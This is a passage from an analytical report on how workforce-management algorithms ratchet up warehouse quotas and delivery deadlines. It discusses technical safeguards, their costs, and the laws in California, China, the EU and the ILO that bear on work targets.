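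In the earlier example, seven of ten riders go against the traffic, and the platform cuts its predicted delivery time from 30 minutes to 25. The prediction is the time that 60% of deliveries meet. If the platform detects two of the illegal trips and removes them from its data, five of the remaining eight deliveries still took 25 minutes, so the prediction doesn't change. If it removes three, only four of the remaining seven were that fast, and the prediction rises to 30.

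Location data may show that a rider was on the wrong side of the road, but a warehouse scanner can't detect whether someone lifted a box alone. A firm might also punish workers for the violations it detects while keeping their fast times in the data. If every rider breaks the law on a particular route, removing the illegal trips leaves no data, and the platform has to estimate the trip time from maps and traffic light timings.

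### Fixed periods and downward updates

A firm could promise to leave a target alone for a year. On its own, this only makes updates less frequent, and both targets would still pass 110 on the third update. In Weitzman's model, workers with individual targets also keep much more of the bonus for an extra unit when targets update yearly instead of weekly, so they have more reason to work fast during the year. That faster work may make the next target jump.

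The promise prevents a climb only if the firm also agrees not to base the next target on output from the fixed period. For instance, the firm could change the target only when new equipment shortens the measured walking distance. Without a rule for updating it, a fixed target goes out of date as the work changes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly point out that medical scores become less accurate if nobody updates them as patients and treatments change.

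Targets should also fall after bad weeks as readily as they rise after good ones. In the earlier example with lucky and unlucky weeks, a target that could only rise went up to 136, and adjusting it equally in both directions would bring it back to 120. To get below that, the firm has to lower the target faster than it raises it. If it closes half the gap between the target and the week's result after a bad week, but only a quarter after a good one, the target hovers around 115.

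This doesn't help in the runaway warehouse. People there work 5 units above the target on average, so they still exceed it in a week that is 4 units worse than usual. Until they reach their physical limit, the software records no misses and so doesn't lower the target. Managers can also undermine the rule in the settling warehouse by labelling bad weeks as exceptions. If they exclude a week because of a snowstorm, they should also exclude weeks in which unusually easy orders raised output.

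### Alarms that stop the updates

The last safeguard is to stop updating the target when injuries or resignations increase. Stopping leaves the current target in place, so the firm also has to return to an earlier target that was safe. It also has to notice the increase early enough. If targets update weekly and the firm counts injuries quarterly, the settling target will be at about 119.5 by the first count and the runaway target will be at 160.

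The alarm is unreliable when injuries are few. Suppose a warehouse with 500 workers normally has five injuries a quarter, and a higher target raises the expected number to 7.5. If the alarm goes off at ten injuries, chance alone will trigger it in about 3% of normal quarters, and it will go off in only about 22% of quarters with the higher target. If 44% of injuries go unreported and the firm lowers the trigger to seven reports to compensate, the chance of detecting the increase in a given quarter is about 13%.

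An alarm based on reports also gives managers a reason to discourage reporting. Resignations are harder to hide, but people quit for many reasons, and they may stay in a painful job when there are few others. In the poultry study, only about one in five workers with moderate or severe pain took time off for it, so absences miss a lot too. Surveys by outside researchers in that study found pain that workers had not reported to their employers. A regular survey whose answers managers can't trace to individuals would probably be a better alarm than the injury log.

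Fybish and Susnjak suggest basing the level of human intervention on how strongly predictions change outcomes and how serious the effects are. A work target can change behaviour a lot and cause lasting injuries, so on that basis a person outside the production team should decide when the updates may start again.

### What the constraints cost

Lowering the pace from 120 units an hour to 110 reduces each person's output by about 8%, so a warehouse with 500 workers would need about 46 more people to handle the same volume. The Star Tribune's *USDA says pig, poultry workers have high injury risk* notes that faster lines cut costs, so a plant that adds staff to lower the piece rate gives up some of that saving.

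Firms may reject such measures even when their own analysts recommend them. Amazon's leaders did so after Project Soteria because the measures might "negatively impact" productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Amazon calls the Senate report's main premise, that it accepts injuries for the sake of productivity, "fundamentally flawed". A lower pace can save money on sick leave, compensation and hiring, but nobody has published the figures needed to work out whether those savings would outweigh the lost output at a particular warehouse.

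When firms pay per job, workers bear much of the cost of slowing down. Suppose a rider earns 6.5 yuan per order and completes four orders an hour, making 26 yuan. If safer riding lowers this to 3.5 orders, the rider earns 22.75 yuan an hour and has to work more than nine hours to earn what used to take eight. The extra time on the road cancels part of the safety gain. Raising the fee to about 7.4 yuan would keep hourly earnings the same, with the platform or its customers paying the difference.

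A safe minimum delivery time also makes customers wait longer, so a platform that adopts one might lose business to a rival that doesn't, unless the same minimum applies to both.

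## What the law requires of work targets

A law or an industry agreement can set the same minimum delivery time for rival platforms, but few existing rules do this. Most require firms to tell workers their targets or to check how those targets affect them. Hardly any regulate how a firm uses last month's work to set next month's target.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
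|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 guidance | Food-delivery riders | Rejects the "strictest algorithm" and asks for a middle value | Guidance to platforms |
| China's 2025 delivery standard | Food-delivery riders | Limits the riding speed that a deadline can assume | Voluntary |
| California's AB 701 | Workers in large warehouses | Requires disclosure and bans quotas that prevent breaks or safe work | In force since 2022 |
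| EU Directive 2024/2831 | People who work through platforms | Requires disclosure, risk assessment and human review | Four of 27 countries met the deadline |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | People who work through platforms | Requires transparency and review of automated decisions | Binds only countries that ratify it |

### Telling workers what the target is

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across several. It defines a quota as a speed or amount of work that employees must meet within a set time or risk discipline. A target called a "goal" or "expectation" is therefore still a quota if missing it can lead to a write-up.

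Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota, as the California Labor Commissioner's Office explains in its *AB 701 Legislative Report*. The description must include the number of tasks, the time allowed and any discipline for falling short. Workers who believe a quota has made them miss breaks or work unsafely can request their own speed data for the last 90 days. An employer who doesn't provide the records within 30 days faces a $750 penalty.

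Ninety days is long enough to see a target climb. In the settling warehouse with weekly updates, a worker of average speed would see their output rise from 105 units an hour to almost 120, but they couldn't tell from their own data whether the target had gone up because colleagues were speeding up too.

Athrappully (2024) lists Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington as states that have since passed similar laws. Some of these laws give workers more of the information they would need to spot a loop. New York's law lets workers request six months of combined speed data for people doing similar work at the same site, which they could compare with old quota notices. Minnesota's law requires employers to announce a quota increase at least one working day before it applies. Its definition of a quota also covers systems that divide a worker's day into time on task and time off task.

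### Amazon's fine and the "no fixed quotas" defence

In June 2024, the California Department of Industrial Relations announced penalties of $5,901,700 against Amazon for quota violations at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands (*Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas*, 2024). The total comes from 59,017 violations at $100 each, according to 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024, an average of about 20 violations, or $2,000 in penalties, per worker.

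The citations in this case were for failing to give written notice of quotas, so the state didn't have to prove that the pace was too fast. Fortune (2024) nevertheless reported it as a case of a company endangering people by working them too hard.

Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas and evaluates people over a long period "in relation to how the entire site's team is performing" (KQED, *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*). Labor Commissioner Lilia García-Brower answered that this was "exactly the kind of system" the law was about. Carrie Stone, a worker, told CalMatters (2024) that people who missed their rate got a write-up or verbal coaching.

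García-Brower's argument is stronger, because the statutory definition depends on whether people face discipline for missing a standard and doesn't require the standard to stay the same.

The notice rule is awkward for a firm that judges people by rank. If the cut-off is the slowest five percent of this week's workers, nobody knows on Monday how many items a worker will need by Friday to stay above it. To give workers a number in advance, the firm has to fix it for at least a short period, though it can raise the number for the next one.

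Amazon appealed and was waiting for a hearing when KQED reported the case. No outcome appears to have become public since.

In May 2024 Senator Edward Markey introduced the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, a federal bill. Athrappully reports that it would have required written notice of quotas and banned quotas that rely on constant intrusive surveillance or interfere with breaks and toilet use. Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025.

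### Limits based on breaks and safety rules

Under AB 701, employers also can't require or enforce a quota that keeps workers from taking their meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there and back) or following health and safety rules.

Suppose an eight-hour shift includes 40 minutes for rest breaks and toilet trips. A worker who handles 120 items an hour can handle 880 in the remaining time, or 110 for each hour of the shift. A quota of 120 for every hour of the shift would require 960 items. To reach it, the worker would have to skip the breaks or speed up to about 131 items an hour.

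But if workers speed up to 131, they can meet the quota and still take their breaks. The break rule therefore protects their break time but doesn't limit how hard they work between breaks, and the highest quota it allows rises as they get faster.

Health and safety rules could set a firmer limit, but AB 701 doesn't specify a maximum number of items per hour, so an inspector has to show that a particular pace breaks an existing safety rule. Washington state's failed citations against Amazon under workplace safety law suggest how hard it can be to prove that a pace is hazardous.

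### China's rule against the "strictest algorithm"

China's 2021 guidance is unusual because it addresses how work targets are calculated. Seven national bodies, led by the State Administration for Market Regulation, issued it on 26 July 2021. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*, a newsletter that includes a full translation, interprets the guidance's term "strictest algorithm" as one that keeps learning from riders and pushing them to new limits.

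Under the guidance, platforms must not use the strictest algorithm as the standard for judging riders. They should set reasonable levels for measures such as order numbers and punctuality, using methods that include *suanfa quzhong*, literally "the algorithm taking the middle". They should also relax delivery times "appropriately".

Basing a target on the middle value is better than basing it on the best performance. Suppose five riders cover the same route in 22, 26, 28, 30 and 34 minutes. Four of them would miss a 22-minute deadline based on the fastest rider, but only two would miss a 28-minute deadline based on the middle value.

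But using the middle value doesn't end the loop. If all the riders want to be at least a minute early, the three slowest cut their times to 27 minutes, which becomes the new middle value. They then ride in 26 minutes, and the deadline falls to 26. The warehouse whose target climbs from 100 to 120 also uses a middle value, the average.

The instruction to relax delivery times could have more effect, because the extra minutes act as a buffer. However, the guidance gives no number of minutes and no method for calculating the middle. That September, Caixin Global reported, Meituan was using the longest of several estimates, which allows more time than using the middle one.

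Draft rules published in October 2026 would regulate platforms' algorithms more broadly. Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* describes a 54-article document from the labour ministry, open for public comment until 8 November. Tang's (2026) *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* reports that the rules would also secure minimum pay and rest periods and curb arbitrary fines. Limits on fines could weaken the loop, because riders who lose less money for lateness have less reason to speed.

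### Minimum delivery times

China's national standard for food delivery, published in December 2025, limits the speed that platforms use to calculate deadlines. They should assume that riders average no more than 15 km/h, whereas some had used the 25 km/h limit for electric bikes, Cheng (2025) reports in *New rules for food delivery sector*. A 3 km trip takes 12 minutes at 15 km/h and 7.2 minutes at 25 km/h, so the lower speed adds almost five minutes to the deadline. Platforms should also allow for weather, road conditions, other orders the rider is carrying and buildings without lifts.

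The assumed speed doesn't depend on riders' records, so speeding can't shorten the time allowed for travel. The time allowed for collecting the food or climbing the stairs could still shrink if the platform estimates it from riders who rush. The standard is voluntary, but Meituan, JD and Taobao said they would follow it.

In 2023 Shanghai's online-shopping chamber of commerce set minimum times for whole deliveries, with guidance from the commerce commission and traffic police. Riders should get at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 km and 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5 km. In May 2026 the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation wrote in reply to a city legislator that the main platforms were following the 30-minute minimum (*对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复*, 2026).

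These minimums would stop deadlines from shrinking indefinitely, but they are too low to have prevented the best-known cuts. Even the 38 minutes that Jin Zhuangzhuang's Meituan station allowed for 3 km in 2018 is above Shanghai's minimum. But that minimum would have helped the Meituan rider quoted by Pekingnology who had 20 minutes to collect and deliver an order one kilometre away.

The Shanghai regulator added that no national or local law fixes a delivery time. It preferred industry pledges for now because legislation takes a long time. In its view, platforms may legally advertise very fast delivery if they can reliably keep the promise.

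### Limits on what the software learns from

In *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation responded to public concern that traffic violations kept shortening estimated delivery times. It reported that platforms had removed orders from their algorithms' samples if the delivery was obviously too fast or involved a traffic violation.

This is evidence about the loop, because platforms could remove such orders only if their samples had contained them. The software had therefore been learning from at least some illegal trips. The reply doesn't give how many orders were removed or how much delivery times changed, so the effect may have been small.

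Platforms check whether riders' behaviour is plausible by comparing their phones' location data with map data, and police send the platforms warnings based on violations and accidents. Neither source will reveal every illegal shortcut, and the undetected ones that remain in the data may be enough to keep the predicted time short.

To protect workers' privacy, the EU directive bars platforms from processing some kinds of data, such as data on workers' emotional or psychological state. But a target-setting loop needs only delivery times or work rates, which platforms can still collect.

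### The EU's ban on undue pressure

Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, regulates the software that manages people who work through apps. Under Article 12, platforms must assess whether their automated systems expose workers to accidents, physical strain or stress, and take steps to prevent harm. They may not use these systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or endangers their health.

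The directive doesn't define undue pressure. A deadline that riders can meet only by breaking traffic laws seems to qualify. It is harder to say when a deadline that gets ten seconds shorter every week becomes unlawful, because no single update adds much pressure.

The ban covers only people in an employment relationship, so it may not protect a self-employed courier. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, explain that the directive presumes people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. The ban will therefore protect many riders only if that presumption works.

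Other parts of the directive also protect self-employed people. Platforms must tell them how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss them. They can ask for human review of significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

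Suppose software recommends suspending a rider for ten late deliveries. A reviewer might find that slow restaurants caused six of them and let the rider keep working. But if the reviewer accepts the platform's deadlines as correct, they won't discover that the deadlines are too short.

Platforms must therefore also evaluate, at least every two years, how their systems' decisions affect people. That is slow compared with a loop that updates weekly. In the settling warehouse, the target would be close to its final value about 21 months before the evaluation might be due.

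Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before they change their systems. A firm could argue that routine retraining doesn't count as a change, even if it produces a new deadline every week. Representatives could therefore ask for consultation whenever a deadline has shortened by more than an agreed amount.

### Who met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied. Simet and Bacciarelli reported just before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some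 governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

Until a country passes its own law, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, as it did in 2025 when it ordered Germany to pay €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers.

Regulators can already act against some automated decisions. In August 2026 Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The case did not concern how Uber set the pace of drivers' work.

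### An international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, its first treaty on platform work, on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The convention covers self-employed people as well as employees.

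According to De Stefano's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026*, the convention includes rights to information about automated systems, to written explanations and to meaningful human review of automated decisions. It also links the responsible use of these systems to collective bargaining. Each country decides whether to ratify the convention, and the practical effect will depend on its national laws.

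Neither the convention nor the EU directive covers an ordinary warehouse that sets its employees' pace with similar software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that workers under comparable automated control may have different safeguards depending on whether they work for a platform or a conventional employer. American quota laws, by contrast, cover large warehouses but not food-delivery riders.

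### Reviews that start with injuries or negotiations

High injury rates can also lead to an investigation. The California Labor Commissioner's Office has listed warehouses whose injury rate is at least 1.5 times the average, to help it decide where to investigate. Minnesota's statute requires an investigation when a warehouse's rate is at least 30% above the industry average.

Such triggers work even if the firm never admits to having a quota, but they depend on complete injury records. Suppose the average is 5 recorded injuries per 100 workers and a warehouse really has 8. If it leaves a quarter of them off its records, it reports 6, which is 20% above average and too low to trigger an investigation in Minnesota.

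In China, negotiations between platforms and workers' representatives are becoming a common way to review algorithms. In September 2025, after collecting nearly 10,000 suggestions, Ele.me signed a national agreement that covers more than 4 million riders. Huanqiu's *征集响应万条建议、普惠超400万城市骑士 饿了么签订平台算法和劳动规则协议* reports that the agreement includes better routes and a gradual end to penalties for lateness. By 10 November 2026, 18 large platforms in food delivery, parcels, ride-hailing and freight had signed agreements on algorithms and labour rules, covering more than 25 million workers, according to Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026).

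Negotiators can ask about delivery times on particular routes, which a national law can't cover in detail. How much they achieve depends on whether the platform shows them the data behind its deadlines and whether they can refuse a change.

### Whether the rules have changed anything

No published study shows that any of these rules lowered work targets, injuries or traffic violations. Most of the available evidence is complaints, official statements and individual accounts.

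In AB 701's first year, California received 168 reports of violations. Of these, 93 alleged that a quota prevented safe work, 87 that it kept people from using the toilet and 75 that it interfered with meals. The Labor Commissioner's Office wrote to 1,105 employers about the law, and only 361 replied. Its report to the legislature was supposed to include data on quotas at warehouses with high injury rates, but those data were "not yet available".

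A better test is possible because the states' laws took effect at different times. Researchers could compare injuries at similar warehouses before and after each law, using the reports that employers send to OSHA. They would also need old quota notices, since better equipment could reduce injuries even if the pace of work stayed the same.

Evidence from China is mixed. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) cites a Tianjin rider who said that orders with a normal limit of 30 minutes got about 50 minutes in heavy rain. That is a substantial extension, but it is one person's account of unusual weather. Reports that accidents and violations fell after Ele.me's reforms in Shanghai still give no figures.

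Platforms don't seem to follow all of the 2021 guidance. Under that guidance, platforms should stop sending orders for 20 minutes to anyone who has delivered continuously for more than four hours. In 2026 the Shanghai regulator reported that Taobao's app reminds riders to rest after four hours but doesn't force a 20-minute break until they have worked eleven hours. Meituan first reminds riders after eight hours and makes them stop after twelve.

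The EU directive and the ILO convention are too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

### Objections about cost and secrecy

Companies and investors worry about the cost of such rules. Meituan lost about $60 billion in market value in the two days after the Chinese guidance appeared, and news reports blamed the guidance for much of the fall. But the guidance also called for minimum pay and social insurance, and investors were nervous about Chinese technology companies in general, so we can't infer from the fall what longer deadlines would cost. Analysts quoted in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) expect financial pressures and difficulties with enforcement to limit the effect of the 2026 draft rules too.

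Cost is a stronger objection to slowing targets down than to disclosing them, because slower targets may require more staff. A firm that disciplines workers for missing a target already knows what the target is and can tell them at little cost.

Firms may also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* proposes a public register of every algorithm that affects how a company manages its workers. Each entry would give the algorithm's purpose, its training data and the importance of each input, which could be rated high, medium or low. Workers' representatives could see more sensitive details in confidence.

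The most useful information about a work target can be given in one sentence. Stephens's brief account of how Amazon set its pre-pandemic rates is enough to show workers that their pace affects later targets, and it reveals no source code.

Employers have another reason not to tell workers that their current performance affects later targets. Estimates by Abeler and colleagues suggest that workers who understand this would slow down or need higher bonuses.
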